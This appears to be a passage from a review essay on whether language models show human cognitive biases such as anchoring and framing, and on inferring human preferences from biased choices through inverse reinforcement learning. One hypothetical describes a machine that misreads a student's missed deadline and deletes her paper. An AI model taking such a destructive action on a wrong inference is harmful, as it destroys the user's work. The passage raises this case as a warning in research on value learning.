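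These findings are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on a test where a positive score means that a model tends, as people do, to accept arguments because their conclusions are believable. After fine-tuning on their original examples, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Pretraining may determine the direction of a model's bias, and fine-tuning how much that bias affects its answers. The "no" bias suggests that fine-tuning can also add errors of its own.

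### Gambles and probabilities

Newer models avoid some well-known human errors even on unfamiliar questions. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles, written to resemble classic ones without repeating them. They varied the order of the options, whether the gambles involved gains or losses, and whether they stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past outcomes.

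Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually took the gamble with the higher average payoff. Their choices changed little with the order or the switch between gains and losses. The researchers compared the choices of frontier models and people with those of an agent that always maximises the average payoff. The correlations were between 0.86 and 1 for reasoning models, below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. The figure for people was probably so low because the researchers had picked gambles that bring out human errors.

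The conversational models did not choose much like people either. The choices of the closest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's, and switching between gains and losses affected the conversational models more than it affected people. So these models did not copy people accurately, or make the same errors for reasons of their own.

Training in mathematics seems to account for much of the difference between the conversational and reasoning models. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, and its mathematical version like the reasoning models. Asking for more reasoning was less effective. Most conversational models chose better when they had to give a one-sentence explanation, but often did worse again when they had to give a longer mathematical one.

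*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) also found that OpenAI's models stopped treating gains and losses differently when risky choices were presented as mathematics problems. But when several options had the same average payoff, the models tended to pick the safe one. This is not an error, since picking the safe option did not lower their average payoff. They may have learned a preference for safety from people, or may just have used safety to break the tie.

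Estimates of probability have become more consistent too. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on this rule:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

X is the event in question, and the sum runs over every possible state z of something the model has to infer. Suppose a model assigns a 70 per cent chance to a news source being careful. It gives the source's report a 90 per cent chance of being true if the source is careful and 40 per cent if it is careless. It should then give the report a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75 per cent chance of being true overall. Potash asked for each number separately, so the models could not see their other answers.

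GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed this target by less than two percentage points on average. Some other models did much worse, and not always for the same reason. Potash worded some questions in three ways. Averaging across the wordings removed most of GLM 5.3's contradictions, as it would random noise, but those of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash persisted.

Haiku tended to rate a combination of claims as more likely than its answers about the individual claims implied. This resembles the conjunction fallacy. Gemini made the opposite error, so whatever causes these contradictions does not push every model toward the human error.

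Models that reasoned for longer were not more consistent. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, and three less consistent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200. When a model reasoned for longer about some wordings of a question than others, it was no more consistent on those wordings. Potash did not deliberately vary the amount of reasoning, so this is only indirect evidence of how more reasoning would affect consistency.

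### Anchoring and longer reasoning

Kraishan (2026) did vary it in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. He gave seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, five questions on each of six biases from Malberg and colleagues' collection. Each question had a neutral version and one designed to bring out the bias. A score of 1 means the biased version moved the answer all the way along the scale in the direction of the human bias, and −1 means it did so in the opposite direction.

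| Bias | Average score | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Yes |
| Framing (choosing differently when gains become losses) | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | No |
| Persisting with a failing project | −0.07 | No |
| Judging by how easily examples come to mind | −0.04 | No |

Only anchoring went in the human direction, and it did so in all seven models. The loss aversion score is large but unreliable, because the five questions gave very different results. A negative score is also not always an error. Kraishan notes that an agent maximising its average winnings would score below zero on the loss aversion questions.

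Kraishan set reasoning limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but the models did not use them as he intended. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the lowest limit. He therefore compared the biases with the number of tokens each model used, and none of the six biases reliably shrank as that number grew. The anchoring result is the easiest to interpret. The loss aversion result is harder to interpret because a model that reasoned its way to better choices could look more biased, as its score would move further below zero.

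Asking the models to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, by an average of 0.015. This is less than a tenth of the effect and could be due to chance.

Other evidence is more favourable to reasoning. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) simulated negotiations in which a seller used anchoring to get a higher price. As buyers, the reasoning models o1 and QwQ resisted anchoring better than ordinary models when warned about it, and QwQ did so even without a warning. But QwQ was also trained differently from the ordinary model it was compared with, so extra thinking may not be the cause. Kraishan's experiment avoided this problem by testing GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each with reasoning on and off.

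The two tasks also differ in what the anchor means. A buyer can work out that a seller has a motive for naming a high price. One of Malberg and colleagues' questions asks a manager, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" A model, like a person, may take this as a hint that 74% is reasonable, and more thought might not lead it to reject that.

Anchoring may also work differently in language models than in people. Research reviewed in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that anchoring effects can appear relatively early in the stack of layers that processes each token. This looks more like an immediate influence on the estimate than the gradual adjustment that may cause anchoring in people. The paper also cites evidence that models with low confidence in an answer are susceptible to anchors even when the answer is accurate. *Anchors in the Machine*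 (2025) found that anchoring varied in strength across models, and likewise does not conclude that they share the human mechanism.

Reasoning can make a bias worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how much an option's position affected the choices of four small models. When the models explained their reasoning first, the effect at least tripled in two of them, almost tripled in a third, and reversed in the fourth. Position affects larger models too. In a shopping experiment in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), GPT-5 was 31 percentage points less likely to choose a product if it came first in a list of three.

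### What a model's errors reveal about people

A human-like error in a language model is weak evidence of a shared limit, because the model may have learned it from human writing. The horizon effect in early chess programs is better evidence, since those programs did not learn from examples of human play. Anchoring could still come from a shared limit, but its persistence in language models does not prove this.

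A model may make an error because it learned the error from people. This is less of a concern when a model avoids an error, provided the question is new enough that the model could not have memorized the answer. GPT-5.1 makes nearly the same choices whether options are described as gains or losses. Because GPT-5.1 has finite resources, this result shows that finite resources do not make framing effects unavoidable.

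GPT-5.1's performance doesn't show that people could avoid framing effects with the brains they have. The model has had extensive training in mathematics and can keep a written record of its working, while people usually compare gambles in their heads. Framing effects could therefore be due to a human limit, such as a small working memory, or they could be idiosyncratic errors. To tell which, researchers would have to test people who have similar training and can write down their working.

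A more useful experiment on anchoring would be to train the same network on two sets of text, one with no examples of people being influenced by irrelevant numbers. If both versions anchored equally, copying people would be an unlikely explanation.

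## Inferring what someone wants from imperfect choices

To infer what a person wants from their choices, an observer also has to work out how the person makes those choices. A mistake about one usually causes a mistake about the other. AI researchers call the task of inferring rewards from observed behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to behave from the rewards it receives.

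### One choice, three explanations

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now, or follow a path to another reward three steps away that the observer thinks is worth 10. The agent takes the 5. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The agent values the distant reward at less than 5.
- The agent would value it at 10, but plans only two steps ahead and never finds it.
- The agent knows about it and values it at 10, but discounts rewards by 1 / (1 + d), where d is the number of steps. From three steps away, the 10 is worth only 10 / 4 = 2.5.

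The observer can tell these apart by changing the choice:

| Change to the choice | Values the distant reward below 5 | Plans two steps ahead | Discounts by 1 / (1 + d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Takes the 5 | Takes the 5 | Takes the 5 |
| Distant reward is two steps away | Takes the 5 | Takes the other | Takes the 5 |
| Both rewards are available now | Takes the 5 | Takes the other | Takes the other |
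| More time to think | Takes the 5 | Takes the other | Takes the 5 |
| Choice comes ten steps in advance | Takes the 5 | Chooses arbitrarily | Takes the other |

Moving the larger reward to two steps away brings it within the short planner's view, but the discounter still values it at only 3.3. More thinking time also helps only the short planner, and only if it stopped planning for lack of time. If the choice comes ten steps before the smaller reward, the discounter values the 5 at 5 / 11 = 0.45 and the 10, now thirteen steps away, at 10 / 14 = 0.71, so it commits to the larger reward. The short planner can't see either reward from there, so we learn nothing from its choice unless someone tells it where the paths lead.

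The right way to help also depends on the explanation. The first agent needs no help, the second needs to know about the distant reward, and the third might want a way to commit itself in advance.

These tests can mislead an observer who has left out the true explanation. Suppose a fourth agent discounts exponentially, with each step reducing a reward's value by a quarter. It values the distant reward at 4.2 from three steps away and 5.6 from two, so it switches when the reward moves closer, as the short planner does. An observer who considered only the first three explanations and tried only this test would wrongly conclude that the agent did not look far enough ahead, when it knew about the reward from the start but was impatient.

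### Why more behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such a list of explanations, no amount of behaviour can reveal what someone wants. They describe behaviour as:

π = p(R)

The reward function R specifies how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. The policy π (pi) lists what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows all of π, so the observer would know the result of every test in the table without running it.

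Even then, any reward function can fit the behaviour. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. Three pairs of planner and reward function show how different the explanations can be:

- **No preferences.** The person values everything at zero, and the planner simply produces π.
- **Full rationality.** The person values whatever they do in each situation at 1 and everything else at 0. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate value.
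- **Full anti-rationality.** The person values whatever they do at −1 and everything else at 0. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate value.

Three accounts of a smoker who regrets her habit all predict her behaviour perfectly. The first is that she wants nothing, the second is that she loves both smoking and saying she regrets it, and the third is that she hates both.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description of the planner and reward function. They show that this rule does not help:

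1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward function produces π, so a program for π need be only slightly longer than the program for the pair.
2. Once a program has π, a few more instructions turn it into any of the three pairs above. For example, the instruction for full rationality is to assign 1 to each action in π and 0 to the rest.
3. Each of the three pairs is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

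If K is the length of the shortest program and c is the length of the extra instructions, then:

K(any of the three pairs) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

A similar argument applies to the true pair of planner and rewards. If the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner reverses the signs again before it acts, the behaviour stays the same. Both reversals can be described in a short instruction, so an account in which the person wants the exact opposite of what they really want is about as simple as the true one.

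Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably much more complicated than the three above. A full account of anchored prices, for example, would have to include how far an anchor moves each person's price for each product, and why it seems to matter more for chocolates than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known pair of gambling problems, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

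This last part is a conjecture, and the proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair had the shortest description. But the sign reversal alone means that an assistant relying only on behaviour and simplicity would have no reason to help someone get what they want rather than its opposite.

### What an observer has to assume

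People often judge correctly what others want, so the theorem doesn't rule such judgements out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, such as that others usually try to get what they want. They call these normative assumptions, because they are partly about what counts as rational.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many such assumptions a machine would need. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, would let the machine learn much more from psychology papers and novels. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. The machine might then treat a psychology paper as just another thing a human did, without learning from it which human choices are mistakes.

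He gives anchoring as a difficult case because it is formally very close to a taste. The pricing experiments described earlier support this, since an anchor may have helped create the value a student stated. Experts may also disagree about the labels. In 2026, Bernheim and colleagues compared three tests for improvable choices and got incompatible results on the same kinds of gamble.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people often discount the future more in their actions than in their stated views, and this difference could help reveal a bias. The comparison is a sensible way to get more information, but approval is also behaviour, so the observer still has to assume that it is usually closer than actions are to what the person wants.

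### Limits the observer can know in advance

An observer can learn about some of an agent's limits without studying its choices. A clock shows how long someone had to think, and a computer's specifications show how fast it can calculate. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give the example of two law students who fail an exam. One reads slowly and has a poor memory, so lack of ability is a plausible explanation. The other reads quickly and has an exceptional memory, so they more likely didn't care enough about passing.

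The same reasoning applies to the agent that took the 5. Suppose it had 35 options at each step, as in a typical chess position, and time to examine 2,000 possibilities. There are 1,225 two-step paths but about 43,000 three-step paths, so it could easily have missed the distant reward. Suppose the observer initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the agent would prefer that reward to the 5. If the agent could not have found the reward, it would have taken the 5 whatever it preferred, so the observer's estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

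If the agent had plenty of time, did not discount, and made the wrong choice one time in ten, it would take the 5 with a probability of 0.1 when it preferred the distant reward and 0.9 when it did not. The estimated probability that it prefers the distant reward should therefore fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10 per cent. Taking the 5 is strong evidence here, although it was no evidence in the previous case, and the observer can tell the two cases apart by how much time the agent had. The calculation is less certain for a selective planner, which might find the distant reward after checking only a few paths.

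*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes using resource-rational analysis to infer what people want from their imperfect choices. A theory of how agents use limited resources can predict errors that are missing from a list of known human biases. This matters because nobody knows when such a list is complete, and a missing bias could lead the observer to wrong conclusions. The observer could, for example, start by assuming that people are more likely to use procedures that take little time and memory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this approach may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

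Knowing a person's cognitive limits narrows down the explanations for their choices considerably, but only with two further assumptions. The first is that people use their resources to pursue their own aims, which is a normative assumption. Without it, a person with limited resources could still be fully anti-rational, always choosing the worst action by their own values, because looking for the worst action takes as much computation as looking for the best one. The second assumption is about what people are likely to want, such as food, money or a finished essay. Without it, the person could value whatever they happen to do, which takes barely any planning and so fits within almost any limit.

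Armstrong and Mindermann thought resource rationality might in theory explain many biases as good strategies for the environments in which humans evolved, but that working this out would be extremely difficult. It would also require assuming that people want roughly what evolution favoured, an assumption they rejected. This second objection is strongest when a researcher uses evolution to infer people's goals, and matters less when the researcher uses a stopwatch or a memory test to measure a cognitive limit.

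### What limits leave unexplained

Every agent has a finite memory, but an observer must still measure human limits, such as whether a person can keep four items in mind or seven. Researchers can try to estimate a limit and a goal from the same choices, as Jacob and colleagues did in their work on hidden inference budgets, but estimating either is easier when the observer already knows the other.

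A limit measured in one task may also not apply in another. People might look further ahead when choosing a house than when playing a game for small prizes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions that people make after thinking longer. This is reasonable in general, but in the four-in-a-row game described earlier, people given more time searched deeper but played no better.

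A choice can also be sensible without revealing what the person prefers. For example, the person who stopped at the second of seven gambles never compared it with the fifth, so their choice doesn't show that they preferred the second to the fifth. An assistant with plenty of time should therefore look at the remaining five gambles on the person's behalf.

Idiosyncratic errors are even harder to interpret, because they do not follow from using limited resources well. If people sometimes become more confident in a belief after accepting evidence against it, an observer who assumes resource rationality will look for a hidden constraint or goal to explain this. The observer might conclude, for example, that people value confidence for its own sake. That could be true, but the observer would reach the same conclusion if people's minds had malfunctioned.

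### Learning the biases from examples

Another approach is to let a machine learn people's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated agents that moved around small grids containing good and bad squares. Some agents discounted hyperbolically, some looked only a short way ahead, and others were too confident or too cautious about where their next move would take them. One agent was optimal, and each agent also had a version that chose with softmax noise, for a total of 12.

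Two methods for getting around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumed that each agent planned in the same way on similar grids. In the first, a neural network learned how an agent planned from 7,000 grids where the rewards were known, then used this to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. In the second, the network had no information about the agent's rewards. It first learned to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted its model of the agent's planning and its estimates of the rewards together until both fitted the agent's behaviour.

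To score each method, the researchers planned the best route according to the inferred rewards and checked how much of the possible real reward it collected:

| How the method modelled the agent | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed the agent was optimal | 67% |
| Assumed softmax choice | 80% |
| Learned from grids with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
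| Learned without known rewards or that starting point | 3% |

The last row shows that the theorem matters in practice. Without an initial assumption that the agent was fairly good at getting what it wanted, the network could fit the behaviour but learned almost nothing useful about the rewards.

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong model, but the network planned imprecisely. When the agent was optimal, a method that planned exactly collected 98 per cent of the possible reward, while the learned planners collected about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

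Random noise also made a bigger difference than most of the biases. Although the exact method assumed that agents were close to optimal, it collected between 88 and 99 per cent for every agent without noise, but only 9 per cent for some noisy agents. The biased agents often ended up at the best square anyway, so their behaviour still revealed what they wanted. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases such as the regretful smoker, where the bias changes which option the person ends up with.

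The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong. People probably have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues point out, because they use rules of thumb suited to each one. Shah and colleagues also tested only simulated agents, partly because with real people nobody would know the right answer.

### When mistakes are informative

Biased behaviour can reveal more about what someone wants than rational behaviour does. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including softmax noise, over-optimism, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting. It then measured how well an observer who knew the exact bias could infer the agent's rewards. In small randomly generated problems, with enough data, seven of the eight biases made inference easier than perfect rationality did, at least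 at some strengths. The exception was a simple model of how people value gains and losses.

Rational agents may make the same choice even when their preferences differ. Suppose one person prefers option A to option B by one unit of utility, and a second person prefers it by three. If both were perfectly rational, they would choose A every time, and their choices would look identical. With softmax choice and an α of 1, the first would choose A 73 per cent of the time and the second 95 per cent, so we can infer how strong their preferences are from how often they make mistakes.

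Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation. The observer knew the driver had one of four sets of preferences, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way in all four cases. When drivers planned only three or five steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, while the others still merged. On average, watching the driver who planned three steps ahead reduced the observer's uncertainty from four equally likely possibilities to the equivalent of two, while watching the one who planned seven steps ahead barely reduced it.

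Chan and colleagues suggest that people could act short-sightedly on purpose when showing a robot what they want. All their agents were simulated, so it isn't clear how well this would work with real people. But the result shows that a limit need not prevent an observer from learning someone's preferences if the observer knows what the limit is.

### The cost of a wrong model

In the same simulations, an observer who wrongly treated a biased agent as merely noisy could end up with less accurate beliefs than one who ignored the agent's behaviour and kept their initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one further away. The observer assumes the agent has seen both, and concludes that the nearby reward must be at least nearly as good as the distant one.

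An approximate model of the right bias was often good enough. Observers who knew which bias an agent had, but not its strength, usually did much better than those who assumed softmax choice. In one comparison, the agent looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, while the observer thought it discounted the future heavily. Even this observer did better than one who assumed softmax. So it may be enough to know that someone plans only a short way ahead, without knowing exactly how far. An exact model is still necessary to get more information from an irrational agent than from a rational one.

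Steinhardt and Evans warned in a 2017 essay that an observer with a wrong model of a person can misread what that person wants. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. An observer who doesn't allow for forgetting may also conclude that someone who keeps forgetting their password likes resetting it.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman with nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Finishing earlier was slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. She waited until the last day. After six days, an observer who assumed softmax choice was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, the observer's estimate went back to roughly where it had started, because the observer could explain her behaviour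 only as noise. An observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

A model can therefore predict someone's behaviour well and still misunderstand it. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person simply enjoys boring work will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. An observer who understands the goal could be right every day, but small mistakes about the details could make their predictions worse overall than the first observer's. Researchers who choose the model that predicts best may then choose the one that is wrong about what the person wants.

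Correcting for the wrong bias is also risky. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated how long the work would take, as people tend to do. But an observer who attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoyed the long nights of writing. A machine acting on this conclusion might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

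Some researchers now study mathematically how wrong a model can be before its conclusions fail. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 summary of one such project, covers which kinds of error the standard models can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* analyses how much such errors change the inferred preferences. It notes that the link between what people want and what they do is much more complex than in any of the most commonly used models.

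### Whether there is a true preference to find

All these methods assume that a person has definite preferences underneath their biases. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this assumption in behavioural economics, where many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

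In one experiment, some students received a coffee mug and named the price at which they would sell it. The median was $7.12. Others chose between a mug and various amounts of money, and their median valuation was only $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so such a large difference seems irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

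Their main argument concerns a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with the same feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may still not determine which is better for him overall. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of good reasoning by following his inclination to take the more prominent one. Joe's choice would then depend on the display as much as before, even with all his limits removed.

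If SuperReasoner picked a preference arbitrarily, that would not reveal one Joe already had, even if it met a requirement that rational people always have definite preferences. The definition of an improvable choice has the same problem, because it compares Joe with a perfect planner who has his aims. If those aims don't determine which option is better, the perfect planner has no correct answer to find.

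The objection is strongest when people have to weigh different things against each other, such as health and pleasure. It does not apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for exactly the same electricity have made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Errors in chess are similar, since a player who wants to win and misses a winning move has made a mistake regardless of how they felt about the moves.

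Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* shows that a model of limited thinking can fit someone's behaviour perfectly without settling what they prefer. One version of Howes and colleagues' explanation of decoys, described earlier, says that a person has fixed preferences but only noisy information about them. Suppose a diner leans slightly towards aubergine over one kind of noodles, but chooses those noodles when the menu also includes a worse noodle dish. On this account, she valued the noodles more all along, and the extra dish gave her a hint about her own tastes.

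Aronowitz compares this with an account in which the noisy process is the preference. Both accounts use the same calculations and predict the same choices, but in the second the woman always acts on her preferences, which aren't consistent from one menu to the next. Aronowitz doubts that brain scans would show which account is right, because a theory of rational choice does not specify what a preference should look like in the brain. An assistant ordering for her would still have to choose between them. On the first account, it should order the noodles whether or not the worse dish is on the menu. On the second, it might reasonably let the menu affect what it orders.

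The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues in 2016 that correcting someone's preferences doesn't require an inner rational agent. He described a woman who cares about her health, knows that eating lots of sugar is bad for her, and regrets it when she does. It seems fair to say that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational, and her concern and regret are the evidence. Infante and colleagues answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) with counterexamples, arguing that even this case makes sense only if there is an inner agent.

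Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to resolve the dispute by distinguishing two meanings of rationality. If being rational means reaching conclusions by the right mental process, then finding someone's rational preferences does require a process inside them that produces those preferences. But rationality can also mean that a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together. In this second sense, a corrected preference is one the person would have if their attitudes were consistent, and no hidden agent has to exist. This account answers the psychological objection and fits Hausman's example well, since preferring cake conflicts with most of what the woman thinks and feels.

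It helps less with the mug, because consistency alone doesn't determine which valuation to adopt. Someone who would sell a mug for no less than $7.12 but give up only $3.12 to get one could lower the first figure, raise the second, or settle on something in between.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build their preferences from their reasons and values, and sometimes can't say which of two very different options is better. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a richer country with no political freedom. An observer can represent such a preference as a range of values instead of a single number.

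In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying only on preferences that stay the same when irrelevant details of the situation change. Suppose one person gave both of the median valuations for the mug. Both answers imply that she prefers a mug to $2 and $10 to a mug, so an assistant shopping for her could safely act on either preference. At $5, her answers conflict, so the assistant would have to ask her, and the way it asked might affect what she decided she wanted.
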